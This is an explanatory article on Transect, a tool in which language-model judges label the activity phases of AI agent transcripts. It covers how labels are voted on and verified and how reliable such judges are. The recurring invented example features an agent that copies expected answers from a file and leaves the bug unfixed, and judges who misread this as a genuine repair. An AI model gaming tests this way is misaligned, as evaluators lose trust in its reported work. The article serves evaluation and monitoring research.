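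A layer can also add tags to the phase cards. A reviewer could use a tag such as "opened an unexpected file" to filter the cards or group the token chart.

If a layer's table includes the transcript identifier, Transect shows only the rows for the current attempt. Otherwise, every report includes the whole table. An evaluator reading the report on the fourth attempt might then see the answer file from the first attempt listed there and conclude that the agent had cheated twice.

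For their case study, Pilditch and colleagues wrote one custom scanner to find where references first appeared in the run and another to follow files that agents shared. Writing them required knowing how the agent worked and what its log contained, so Transect's built-in scanners won't be enough to answer every question about a run.

Writing a scanner takes some programming. To make this easier, the package includes four "skills", which are sets of instructions and examples for an AI coding assistant. `using-transect` covers writing a Spec, running an analysis and reading the results. `add-a-layer` explains how to add scanners and report views, and `transect-diagnostics` explains how to investigate missing output and disagreements between judges. `custom-ui` is for presenting the results outside the standard report. One command installs the skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

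The skills are meant to reduce the work of adapting Transect to a new evaluation, though the paper doesn't measure whether they do. An assistant using them could still write a scanner that runs without errors but misses half the files the agent opened. To catch this, the evaluator would need to compare the scanner's output with a few transcripts they had read themselves, which Transect doesn't require. Its reliability audit covers a custom judged scanner only if the scanner's author includes it and supplies the necessary data.

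### What an analysis costs

The structural scanners use some computing time and storage but no paid model calls. The judges account for most of the cost. Their cost depends on how much text they read, how many items they label, how often they repeat the work, and the prices of the chosen models.

By default, the scanner that divides a run into phases gives a judge up to 40 turns at a time. If the payroll orchestrator produced 200 turns with something to label, one pass would take five calls, and three passes would take 15. Transect may then use a model to review some of the labels, and it makes further calls to write the text on the phase cards. It also labels each sub-agent, so a run with a lot of delegation takes more calls.

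Labelling every turn separately takes more work. In the case study, a model labelled each of 580 orchestrator outputs five times under each of two sets of categories, making 5,800 judgements for one run. A custom scanner can reduce the number of calls by putting several judgements into each one.

Repeating an analysis may cost less than running it the first time, because Inspect stores the judges' answers in a response cache and can reuse them when a later analysis makes an identical request. This cache is separate from the prompt cache, which stores text that a model has already processed. The report counts the judges' tokens separately from the agent's, so the evaluator can see how many tokens the analysis added.

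The running time depends on how many calls can run at once and on the model provider's limits, so an evaluator can't predict it from the token count alone. Pilditch and colleagues don't report the cost or running time of their case study, and they state that they have not established any advantage in speed or cost. They also did not compare Transect with running Scout's scanners separately and combining the results by hand.

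## How do language models label what an agent was doing?

Transect's judges choose labels from a list the evaluator has written beforehand. Even an excellent judge will produce poor results if the list is poor, so the evaluator does most of the work before the first model call.

### Writing the Spec

The list goes in the Spec, whose three main parts are a description of the task, a set of activity categories (each with an optional definition) and a set of roles for sub-agents. Here is an invented Spec for a family of software-repair tasks that includes the payroll task.

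| Part | Name | Text the evaluator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Task context | | The agent must repair a faulty program. It may change any file in the project folder. It cannot see the tests that decide its score. |
| Activity | Reading | Studies code, documents or test output without changing the program |
| Activity | Repairing | Changes the program's code to correct the fault |
| Activity | Testing | Runs the program or its tests, before or after a repair |
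| Activity | Setup | Installs software, arranges permissions or coordinates sub-agents |
| Sub-agent role | Background research | Finds out the rules or facts the program has to follow |
| Sub-agent role | Code history | Searches earlier versions of the program for the source of the fault |
| Sub-agent role | Review | Checks a repair that another agent has made |

The order of the rows doesn't matter, and an agent can return to an activity any number of times. One of the activities is meant to cover setup and coordination, and Transect adds such a category if the evaluator hasn't designated one. The scanner that labels sub-agents receives the role definitions but not the task context, so the definitions have to make sense without it.

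Because the Spec doesn't name the judge models, the evaluator can apply the same definitions with a different judge. Pilditch and colleagues advise saving the Spec together with the judge settings. Otherwise, if the labels change between two analyses, nobody can tell whether the definitions or the judges caused the change.

Small differences in wording can move many turns from one category to another. The payroll agent, for example, began by running the program's tests before changing anything. A judge could reasonably call that reading, because the agent was finding out what was wrong, or testing, because it ran the tests. The words "before or after a repair" in the table determine which label applies.

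People who know the subject are likely to spot such problems early. Pilditch and colleagues recommend structured expert elicitation, an established practice in risk analysis. Their example is asking experts where planning an experiment ends and carrying it out begins. Experts can also say which outcomes are worth looking for. Before consulting them, the evaluator reads the task description, the harness's documentation and the code for the test environment, and notes what is missing. A coding assistant with Transect's skills can help find gaps and draft questions for the experts, who then review the proposed definitions.

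Transect saves the final categories and definitions but has no dedicated place to record which expert suggested what. The evaluator has to keep those notes, and should mark which parts came from an expert and which from a coding assistant. An expert's approval of a definition does not show that a judge will apply it correctly.

### When no category fits

Suppose the payroll agent spends ten turns writing a memo to the finance department about how the fault arose. None of the four activities covers this. If the judges had to pick one, they might all pick Setup, and their agreement would make a wrong label look reliable.

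To avoid this, Transect adds the label `none_of_the_above` to both the activities and the sub-agent roles if the evaluator has left it out. A cluster of these labels suggests that the Spec needs another category. Judges can still force a turn into a category where it doesn't belong, so the list may be incomplete even if the label never appears. Transect doesn't add a fallback label to custom scanners, even when they use its helper function for judging, so whoever writes one has to include the label.

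Dubois and colleagues suggest using a similar "other" category when exploring transcripts and having the judge explain each use of it. In the payroll case, an explanation such as "writes a memo about the fault" could almost serve as the name of the missing category.

### Why the categories come before the comparison

Evaluators need to see how agents behave before they can write good categories. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a sample of runs of different lengths, including passes, failures, and runs that hit their token limit. They also suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. If a transcript is too long to read in full, the start and end can be enough to get an impression.

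The categories should stay the same once the evaluator begins comparing runs. Suppose they label model A's runs with the Spec above, notice that the agent often repeats failed repairs, and add a category called Retrying before labelling model B's runs. Model B will probably appear to do less repairing than model A, even if the two behaved identically.

Relabelling model A's runs with the new list would remove that mismatch, but an evaluator who has seen the results could still keep adjusting the definitions until one model looks better, perhaps without realising it. Pilditch and colleagues therefore want the vocabulary to be "pre-registered", meaning that the evaluator settles it before analysing the runs to be compared.

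They also recommend separating the transcripts used to develop the categories from the ones used to test them. For example, an evaluator with 12 transcripts from software-repair tasks might write the Spec after reading four, then test it on the other eight. If the agents in those eight spend much of their time waiting for permissions, the evaluator may want to add a category for waiting. Those eight transcripts have then helped to develop the Spec, so an independent test of the new version needs fresh ones.

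Transect doesn't enforce this separation, and Pilditch and colleagues don't say how many development transcripts are enough. When runs are long, an evaluator may have only a handful. The evaluator can still explore the labels on the runs those labels were based on, as long as they don't present the result as an independent test.

### How a run becomes a series of phases

The `decision_phases` scanner divides a run into phases using a shortened version, or digest, of the main agent's turns. By default, a digest contains up to 300 characters (roughly 50 words) of the agent's message and up to 300 characters of its reasoning, if the log has any in readable form. If the agent delegated work, the digest also includes up to 300 characters from each delegation instruction. It names the tools the agent called as well.

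The judge gets the names of the tools the agent used, but not the commands or code the agent sent to them. At turn 150, the tool name would show that the payroll agent used a file editor, but not that the new code just returned stored answers. The judge would have to learn that from the excerpts of the agent's message and reasoning. In their case study, Pilditch and colleagues used custom scanners that gave the judge each output's full text and the details of its tool calls.

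An evaluator who wants longer excerpts has to set up the phase scanner directly, because the main `transect()` function has no option for excerpt length. The paper says that nobody has shown that the default settings are the best.

With each batch of up to 40 digests, the judge receives the category definitions, the task context from the Spec and up to 2,400 characters of the agent's original prompt. It also receives the label of the preceding phase, if there is one. This helps with continuity between batches, but a mistake at the end of one batch could influence the next.

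The judge returns a proposed set of phases, each with a start, an end and a label. For the start of the payroll run, these might be Testing for turn 1, Reading for turns 2 to 29 and Setup for turn 30, when the orchestrator hands work to its sub-agents. Transect then joins the batches and merges neighbouring phases that have the same label. If one batch ends in Reading and the next begins with it, the report shows a single phase.

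Some turns still have no label at this point. The judge may have skipped some in its reply, and the digests it received left out others. Transect assigns labels to these turns so that the timeline has no gaps, and records where each label came from.

| Source of the label | What happened | Does it count as a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Judged | The judge saw the turn's digest and included the turn in a phase | Yes |
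| Filled | The judge saw the digest but left the turn out of its reply, so Transect copied an earlier label | No |
| Attributed | The turn had no digest, so Transect placed it within the phases already found | No |

Transect gives filled labels a confidence of 0.3 out of 1, which marks them as doubtful. A long band of one colour on the timeline may include turns of all three kinds.

The difference matters most in a run with many sub-agents, because the digests cover only the main agent. If the payroll run's two sub-agents produce turns 31 to 70, those turns take their activity labels from the main agent's phases. They could all appear under Setup, even though one sub-agent spent its 20 turns reading about tax. An evaluator adding up the tokens spent on Reading would undercount them. The evaluator can find the affected turns by checking the source of each label in the `phase_turns` table.

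### The text on the phase cards

After labelling the phases, Transect produces the text for their cards. It sends the phase labels, a selection of digests from each phase, and the available task information to the first judge model on the evaluator's list. For each phase, the model writes a headline and a short summary, and sorts the turns into titled groups. If it returns nothing usable for a phase, the card has a headline based on the label and no summary.

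There is no vote on a phase's summary, so agreement on its label is not evidence that the summary is accurate. The model has the label when it writes the summary, so a wrong label may also make the summary misleading. The evaluator can turn the summaries off and use only the labels and excerpts.

### Labelling sub-agents

A second scanner, `subagent_classification`, gives each sub-agent one label from the roles in the Spec. By default, the judge bases the label on up to 800 characters of the orchestrator's instructions. The label therefore describes the work the orchestrator requested, which may differ from what the sub-agent did.

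Suppose the payroll orchestrator assigns its second sub-agent to review the code's history. The sub-agent looks at two old versions, finds what looks like the fault and spends its remaining turns rewriting the tax function. Transect will still label the sub-agent "Code history". The label is useful for studying how the orchestrator divides up work, but a reviewer who read it as a record of what happened would miss an unrequested change to the program.

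In an experimental mode, off by default, the judge also receives a short digest of the sub-agent's activity, including excerpts from its messages and counts of the tools it used. The judge's instructions are to prioritize the recorded work over the request if the two don't match. With the Spec above, the judge might then answer `none_of_the_above`, because the evaluator didn't define a role for making repairs.

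The experimental mode still needs the text of the instructions, which is all it can use if the log doesn't record the sub-agent's activity. It also gives each sub-agent's work only one label, even if the sub-agent spent half its time on history and half on repairs.

### One judge, repeated passes or several models

The evaluator can choose from three ways of labelling, which Pilditch and colleagues call judging regimes. In the default solo regime, one model goes through the material once. It gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answers, but there is nothing to compare the answers with.

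In the k-roll regime, the same model does the labelling k times. If k is 5, each turn can have up to five labels, and the differences between them show where the model's answers are unstable. Transect stores the replies from each pass separately, so the second pass can't reuse the first one's answers.

In the cohort regime, several models each make one pass. The evaluator can't combine this with repeated passes, so a cohort of three models produces at most three labels for each turn.

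A cohort of models can expose a bias that repeated passes by one model would hide, since five passes by a harsh model would probably all be harsh. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 records of coding agents for the severity of problems such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. The models had different systematic biases, and some tended to score more harshly than others. Scoring severity is a different task from labelling phases, so the result doesn't show how much models differ on the latter, but it is a good reason to compare models before relying on one.

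Models in a cohort can also all miss the same thing. If none of them has access to the payroll agent's code, adding a fourth model won't reveal the copied answers.

### How Transect counts the votes

When a turn has more than one label, Transect chooses the most common one. It then builds the phases from the chosen labels. For each sub-agent, it takes one vote on the work as a whole. Refusals, failed calls and filled labels don't count as votes.

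If two labels tie, the one for which judges stated the higher average confidence wins, with any missing confidence counted as zero. If they are still tied, the order of the judges determines the winner.

In a cohort of two models, every disagreement is a tie, so this rule always selects the label given with higher confidence, whether or not the model that gave it is usually right. A third model would settle many of these ties by majority, although three models can still assign three different labels.

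Transect records two figures for each vote. Agreement is the share of usable votes that went to the winning label. Confidence is the average confidence stated by only the judges who chose that label. If three judges choose Testing with a confidence of 0.9 and two choose Reading, the agreement is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.9. If four calls fail and one returns a usable vote, the agreement is 1, so the reviewer also needs to know how many judges answered.

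### When a verifier takes a second look

In the solo and k-roll regimes, a model called the verifier reviews some of the labels by default. It is the same model that made the original judgements unless the evaluator chooses another. Transect doesn't allow a verifier with a cohort.

Transect sends a phase for review in any of these cases:

- The lowest confidence for any of its judged or filled turns is below 0.6.
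- The lowest agreement for any of its turns is below 0.6.
- It contains no more than two turns with digests, and the phases on either side share a different label.

The last rule catches brief interruptions, such as a single Reading turn in the middle of a long repair, which may be real or may be a mistake by the judge. Under the first rule, one doubtful turn is enough to send a phase of 50 turns for review. In the solo regime, that rule also catches any phase with a filled turn, because the assigned confidence of 0.3 is below the limit.

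A sub-agent's label goes for review if its confidence or agreement is below 0.6.

The verifier also spot-checks labels that met none of these conditions. For phases, the default is 5% of the total or three phases, whichever is larger. A run with 40 phases gets three checks, and a run with 200 gets ten, provided enough phases remain. Transect picks phases from each label in turn, so that a common activity doesn't use up all the checks. If the evaluator sets the share, the minimum of three doesn't apply, so asking for 5% of 40 phases gives two checks.

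The verifier has a 5% chance of spot-checking each sub-agent, with no minimum number of checks. In a run with only two sub-agents whose labels raised no doubts, it has about a 90% chance of checking neither.

The verifier checks up to eight phases at a time, using each phase's current label, some of the digests and the labels of the neighbouring phases. For a sub-agent, it receives the same material as the first judge, plus that judge's answer and explanation. Including the earlier answer may make the verifier more likely to agree with it.

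The verifier then proposes a label from the same list. Transect changes the label only if the verifier proposes a different one with a stated confidence of at least 0.6. It then rebuilds the phases, because a changed label may match the one next to it. If the verifier refuses or gives no usable answer, the original label stays.

### Following turn 150 through the process

Suppose the evaluator analyses the payroll run with five passes by one model. At turn 150, the agent writes, "There's a file of expected values here, so I'll make the results match it", and calls a file editor. The five passes produce these labels:

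| Pass | Label | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairing | 0.70 |
| 2 | Reading | 0.80 |
| 3 | Repairing | 0.60 |
| 4 | Reading | 0.70 |
| 5 | `none_of_the_above` | 0.90 |

Reading and Repairing have two votes each. The average confidence is 0.75 for Reading and 0.65 for Repairing, so Reading wins. The fifth pass had the highest confidence, but its label still loses because Transect uses confidence only to break ties.

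All five passes labelled turns 149 and 151 Repairing, so turn 150 becomes a phase of its own. This phase goes to the verifier for two reasons, either of which would be enough. Only two of the five votes went to Reading, an agreement of 0.4, and the phase is a single turn between two stretches of Repairing. Its confidence of 0.75 would not have led to a review on its own.

The verifier receives the short message, the name of the editing tool, the label Reading and the two neighbours labelled Repairing. It proposes Repairing with a confidence of 0.75. That is above the limit, so Transect changes the label and merges turn 150 into the phases around it. If its confidence had been 0.55, the turn would have kept the label Reading.

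The result is wrong even though every step followed the rules. The Spec defines Repairing as changing the code to correct the fault, but the agent left the fault in place and copied the answers. The timeline shows one unbroken repair, although `none_of_the_above` was the best label available.

Transect keeps all five original labels in the `phase_turn_votes` table, and the review record gives the reason for the review, the old and new labels, and the verifier's confidence. A reviewer looking for turns with low agreement would find turn 150 and could open the transcript there. In the solo regime, the first pass might have been the only one. The evaluator would then have had one label for turn 150, Repairing, with a confidence of 0.70. The turns on either side would have had the same label, and turn 150 itself would not have prompted a review.

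After reading the turn, the evaluator might add a category called Copying answers, defined as using material that reveals the result the program should calculate. This run would then count as a development transcript. The new category would help identify copying when agents mention the answer file in their messages or readable reasoning. If an agent opened the file without comment, the judge would receive little more than a tool name, and a structural scanner for opened files would be more likely to catch it.

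## How far can the labels be trusted?

Suppose the payroll agent had not mentioned the file of expected values at turn 150, and had written only "Updating the tax table so the totals come out right" before calling the file editor. Three models from different companies all label the turn Repairing, with an average confidence of 0.9 and a vote agreement of 1, the maximum. They are all wrong, because the agent copied the answers and left the fault in place.

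These labels are reliable, meaning that repeated judgements agree, but they are not valid, because the judgements are wrong about what they claim to measure. The judges agreed because they all drew the obvious but wrong conclusion from the same misleading sentence.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two judges give a turn different labels and only one label can be right, at least one judge is wrong. Transect's agreement figures can therefore help an evaluator find bad labels, but agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct.

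People can also read too much into a correct label, for example by treating the amount of repair work as a measure of skill. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between judges doesn't show that a category captures what the evaluator cares about, or that the judges apply it correctly to new transcripts.

### Counting agreement

The reliability audit in a Transect report includes several measures of agreement, which can differ widely for the same votes. Vote agreement is the winning label's share of the votes, while pairwise agreement compares every pair of judgements.

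If four of five passes give the label Repairing and one gives Reading, vote agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. The five passes form ten pairs, and only the six pairs among the Repairing votes match, so pairwise agreement is 6/10, or 0.6.

| How five passes split | Vote agreement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Anyone who quotes an agreement figure from a report needs to say which measure it is, because a run with a vote agreement of 0.8 may be no more consistent than one with a pairwise agreement of 0.6.

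Transect calculates the pairwise figure for a whole run by adding up the pairs from all the turns before dividing. A turn with five usable labels contributes ten pairs, a turn with two contributes one, and a turn with one contributes none, so turns on which most of the calls failed have little or no effect on the result.

Member coverage shows how many judgements are missing. For each model and repetition, it gives the share of recorded turns or sub-agents that received a judgement, alongside counts of failed calls, missing replies and filled labels. If one of three models refuses to label 60 of the payroll run's 200 turns, its coverage is 70%. In a cyber test, a judge might refuse to label exactly the turns where the agent does something dangerous, so the agreement figure would depend mostly on harmless turns. Coverage can't reveal a judge that is absent from the records altogether, because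 there is no row to mark as missing.

The audit can also show which category judges disagree about. Its minority-vote figure is the share of votes for a label that lost to another label. If judges voted for Reading 40 times and 16 of those votes lost to another label, the figure is 40%. The evaluator might then start by rereading the definition of Reading.

### Allowing for chance

Judges can agree often without being able to tell the categories apart. If two judges each answer "engineering" nine times in ten, completely at random, and "writing" otherwise, they will agree on 82% of turns. Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are two statistics that try to correct for this. When every turn has the same number of labels, both have this form:

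(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the pairwise figure. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative result means less. The two statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

Suppose two judges label the same ten turns. Each labels nine turns "engineering" and one "writing", but they pick different turns for "writing". They agree on the other eight turns, or 80%, and 18 of their 20 labels are "engineering".

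For alpha, imagine putting all 20 labels in a bag and drawing two without replacement. Chance agreement is the probability that they match:

(18 × 17 + 2 × 1) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.811

Alpha is then (0.800 − 0.811) ÷ (1 − 0.811), or about −0.06.

For AC1, take each category's share of the labels, multiply it by one minus that share, add up the results and divide by the number of categories minus one:

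(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (2 − 1) = 0.18

AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or about 0.76.

The same labels therefore look worthless by alpha and fairly good by AC1. Alpha includes a large correction for luck when most labels are "engineering", because labels drawn at random from that mix would often match. AC1 includes a smaller correction. It is based on the assumption that judges guess only on turns they find hard, and its formula implies that there are few such turns when one category dominates. The two measures are almost equal when the categories are balanced. If the judges had agreed on four engineering turns and four writing turns and split on two, alpha would be 0.62 and AC1 would be 0.60.

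AC1 is a reasonable guide to whether a second judge would usually give the same label, but alpha is a better guide to whether the judges can recognise a particular activity, such as writing. Here there is no sign that they can recognise writing, since each judge used that label once and the other disagreed both times. This matters to anyone looking for a rare behaviour, such as copying answers.

When calculating AC1, Transect counts only the categories that appear in the labels, even if the Spec defines more. If the judges give every turn the same label, Transect reports both statistics as unavailable.

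### What sets off a warning

Transect applies fixed limits to some of these figures and displays an amber or red warning when a result crosses one.

| What Transect checks | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vote agreement across repeated passes by one model | Below 0.80 or above 0.95 | |
| Krippendorff's alpha for a cohort of models | From 0.66 to just under 0.80 | Below 0.66 |
| Share of completed verifier reviews that changed a label, overall or for one category | 0.20 or more | |
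| Label changes in the verifier's random spot checks | | Any |
| Share of classifications missing | Above zero but under 25% | 25% or more |

Agreement above the upper limit of 0.95 triggers a warning. A judge this consistent may be using a shortcut, such as labelling a turn Repairing whenever the agent uses a file editor. But the turns may also be easy to label, and Pilditch and colleagues say that high agreement doesn't by itself show that a judge is relying on category names. With five passes, the judge exceeds the limit if it is unanimous on more than three quarters of the turns and splits 4–1 on the rest, so evaluators can expect to see this warning on good analyses.

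Whether Transect shows an agreement warning can depend as much on the judging regime as on the labels. If one model had labelled the ten engineering and writing turns above in two passes, the mean vote agreement would be 0.9 and Transect would show no agreement warning. If two models had produced the same labels as a cohort, Transect would use alpha instead and show a red warning.

The spot-check rule becomes stricter as a run gets longer. Suppose the verifier wrongly changes 5% of the correct labels it checks. The chance of at least one wrong change is then about 14% with three spot checks and about 40% with ten. A red warning on a long run may therefore result only from the larger number of checks.

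A report from the solo regime has no agreement figures to check, so it may have fewer warnings than a report based on five passes. Pilditch and colleagues say that a lack of warnings doesn't show that the labels are reliable or valid.

### The verifier and stated confidence

The verifier sees the existing label before it answers, so it is not an independent check. A person asked "Is this Repairing?" may be more likely to say Repairing than a person asked "What is this?", and a model may behave the same way. Using a different model as the verifier wouldn't remove that influence.

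*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked each reviewer to label a long agent run before seeing the first person's labels, which gave two independent sets to compare. A Transect user can get closer to this by using a cohort, whose members judge separately, or by running a second analysis with the verifier turned off and a different model.

The share of labels the verifier changes is also not an error rate. Suppose the verifier completes 40 reviews and changes three labels, or 7.5%. In some of the other 37 reviews, it may have accepted a wrong label, or proposed the right one with too little confidence for Transect to apply it. Most of the 40 labels were probably reviewed because something about them looked doubtful, so the rate wouldn't apply to the rest of the run either.

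A judge's stated confidence can be unreliable in a similar way. Of 100 labels given a confidence of 0.9, about 90 will be right if the judge's confidence is calibrated, but an expert might check them and find that only 70 are. The report would not reveal this, because measuring calibration requires labels already known to be correct. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a RAND tool, lists miscalibration among the known problems with language-model judges.

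The report sorts confidence into low, medium and high, with high starting at 0.8, but these bands are only for display. The `confidence_spread` figure, which describes how much confidence varies within a phase, can be more misleading. Transect sets it to zero when the verifier has changed the label, so a reader could take the zero as a sign of certainty even though two judgements of the label differed.

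### The analyst's choices

An evaluator who is unhappy with a set of labels can change the judge, reword a category or label something other than turns. The choice of what to label could lead to quite different descriptions of an agent, each based on correct figures. If 20 of the agent's 100 turns are Testing and contain five tool calls each, while the other 80 contain one each, Testing makes up 20% of the turns but 56% of the tool calls.

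The results also depend on how the models' ratings are combined. In its search for cheating, CAISI used a cut-off of an average rating of 5 out of 10. A case rated 9, 3 and 2 would fall just short, even though one model rated cheating as almost certain. Flagging every case with any rating above 7 would include it, but would also produce more false alarms.

Pilditch and colleagues cite *Many analysts, one data set* (2018) by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, the classic demonstration of how much such choices can affect results. Twenty-nine teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine didn't.

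Language-model judges add more choices, because the analyst now also influences how the data are produced. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and a range of prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos took more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even with the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. In 94.4% of the cases with no real effect, someone who wanted to find one could have got a statistically significant result from at least one combination of model and prompt.

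These tasks involved social science texts and models from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% is not an estimate of Transect's error rate. But an evaluator who uses Transect to compare how much time two agents spend on testing also draws a statistical conclusion from model-written labels. Errors were most common when the evidence was close to the threshold for statistical significance, as it is likely to be when an evaluator compares only a few expensive runs. Careful prompting did little to prevent these errors.

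Transect's records won't show other versions of an analysis that the evaluator tried and left out. Evaluators can guard against this by deciding how to do the analysis before they see the results. They can also run every version they consider defensible and report the full range of results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. With three judge models, two wordings of the categories and two units of analysis, that would mean 12 analyses of the same run.

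### Renaming the categories

The category names are one choice that Transect makes easy to test. A judge's label may depend more on a name such as Repairing than on the definition beneath it. At turn 150, the name fits an agent editing code, but the definition requires a change meant to correct the fault.

The helper function `scramble_spec` copies the Spec, replacing the names with neutral identifiers but keeping the definitions and task context. The evaluator reruns the analysis with this copy. A second function, `descramble`, translates the new labels back so the evaluator can compare them with the originals turn by turn.

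Some labels would change even if the evaluator altered nothing, so the test also needs a repeat with the original names. Suppose two analyses with the original names differ on 24 of 200 turns, and the renamed analysis differs from the first on 30. Most of those 30 differences are probably ordinary variation. A difference on 90 turns would be much stronger evidence that the names matter. Each repeat has to start with an empty response cache, because Inspect may otherwise reuse old answers and make the judge look perfectly stable.

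The function doesn't change category names that appear inside the definitions. In the invented Spec for software repair, the definition of Testing includes the words "before or after a repair", which would still give the judge a hint of an old name. The function also doesn't rename custom vocabularies. And if the evaluator gave a category a name but no definition, renaming it removes the judge's only clue to what the category means, so a change in the labels wouldn't be surprising.

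A large change doesn't prove that the judge relied too much on names, since a good name can clarify a short definition. The labels can also be wrong when the change is small. In the version of turn 150 where all three judges misread the agent's message, they could easily make the same mistake with neutral names.

Evaluators can test other parts of the setup in the same way, for example by removing an instruction that an expert added to the task context. Pilditch and colleagues advise writing down the expected change beforehand. Transect has no general tool for running such tests. It also doesn't mark reports from renamed analyses, so a later reader could mistake one for a normal report.

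### How judges compare with people

Pilditch and colleagues publish no comparison of Transect's labels with experts' labels. Evidence about how accurate Transect's labels are likely to be has to come from studies of other judges, and few of those studies used long agent transcripts. Two that did, both from autumn 2026, looked at agents that use desktop computers by clicking and typing.

Of the two, *OSWorld-Pro* is closer to what Transect does. Its agents work through about nine subgoals in a fixed order, often over hundreds of steps. A judge labels each step with the subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is possible, whether the step makes progress and whether it completes the subgoal. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with more than 67,000 human labels on 305 tasks. The best judge overall was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

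| What the judge decides about each step | Best judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it is aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is possible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether it makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether it completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The scores are out of 100 and use macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally. The first row is encouraging for Transect, because an activity label also identifies what the agent is working on. But this judge received the whole run in one request, including screenshots, and was given the order of the subgoals. Transect's phase judge gets short excerpts, and the agent it labels can return to any activity at any time.

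The judge did much worse at deciding whether the agent could make progress. At its highest reasoning setting, it called a subgoal impossible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators. With reasoning turned off, the figure was 9.7%, so more reasoning moved it further from the human figure. People also agreed with each other less on these questions, though their agreement was still good. A custom scanner that labels whether an agent was stuck will probably be less accurate than one that labels what the agent was working on.

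The other study tests whether judges notice when competent-looking work doesn't match the request. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people carrying out pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions. The median recording has 121 steps. In one example, the instruction was to draw a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as requested. The payroll agent's copied answers are a similar problem, because most of what surrounds them looks fine.

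On the harder of two sets of recordings, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording was the best judge, scoring 80.9%. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%. GPT-5.5 rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings but accepted only 71.8% of the good ones. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, working without tools, accepted 95.2% of the good recordings but rejected only 43.9% of the mismatched ones. A cohort of models like Qwen could agree that a run was fine in more than half of the cases where it wasn't.

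Lù and colleagues built the harder set from recordings that three other models had often misjudged, which partly explains the low scores on it. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the easier set. Removing the search tools lowered its score on the harder set to 68.6%. Transect's built-in judges also work from a fixed extract, so being able to look beyond it might help them, although some of the other models did worse with tools.

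An international exercise led by Singapore and the UK also tested judges on agent transcripts, but it used simulated tools and small tasks, so the runs were probably much shorter. Two judge models and human annotators assessed the same runs, in nine languages, for whether the agents had behaved safely (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The judges disagreed with the annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

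These rates are worse than they may sound. The agents passed only about 35% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure without reading it would have disagreed with the annotators about 35% of the time. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the annotators. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

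The human labels were also open to dispute, since annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a task was harmful. The smaller judge officially supported only English, and each combination of model and language had just one run of 156 tasks. The report's sources suggest the work dates from around mid-2025, so today's judges would probably do better. AISI concluded that judges could not yet reliably replace people in assessing agent transcripts.

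Judges can be consistent and still biased, though the best evidence for this concerns much shorter material. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, mostly by having them choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on repeated tests, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest bias towards an answer's position. With each pair shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would favour each position half the time, and Qwen was off by 19 percentage points. A Transect user could check for a similar bias by listing the categories in a different order and running the judges again.

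Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 84.9% of the time but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance. Chance probably explains only part of this gap. With three possible answers used about equally often, correcting for chance alone would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap may be because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

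Their results give a better reason to test a judge on the task it will do. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another. A judge that labels software repair well may do poorly on scientific research, even with a good Spec for each.

### Correcting for a judge's bias

An evaluator who knows how a judge tends to err can allow for it. AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a post from July 2025, lists several biases that studies have found, including higher grades for models from the judge's own family and a preference for longer answers, though Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in newer judges. The family bias could matter for Transect because an evaluator may use the same model as agent and judge, as happened in Transect's case study. But labelling an activity is different from grading, so the bias may not carry over.

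The post introduces a statistical method that *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. The method treats each score as the result of several influences, including the model under test and whoever did the grading. Suppose a judge and a person both grade some answers from two models, and the judge scores everything about one point higher. A simple average might favour whichever model the judge graded more often. The method estimates the difference between the graders and the difference between the models at the same time, to keep the two separate. It also gives a range of plausible values for each.

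The method could in principle apply to Transect's labels, but AISI presents it as a general way to assess graders and reports no results on long agent transcripts. Estimating how a judge differs from people also requires some human judgements.

### Testing Transect's own labels

To find out how often the labels are right, an evaluator needs an expert to label some of the same turns without seeing the judges' answers. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used a similar design for a different set of judges. Three experts independently assessed 100 agent runs with exactly the information the judges had, but without seeing the judges' verdicts.

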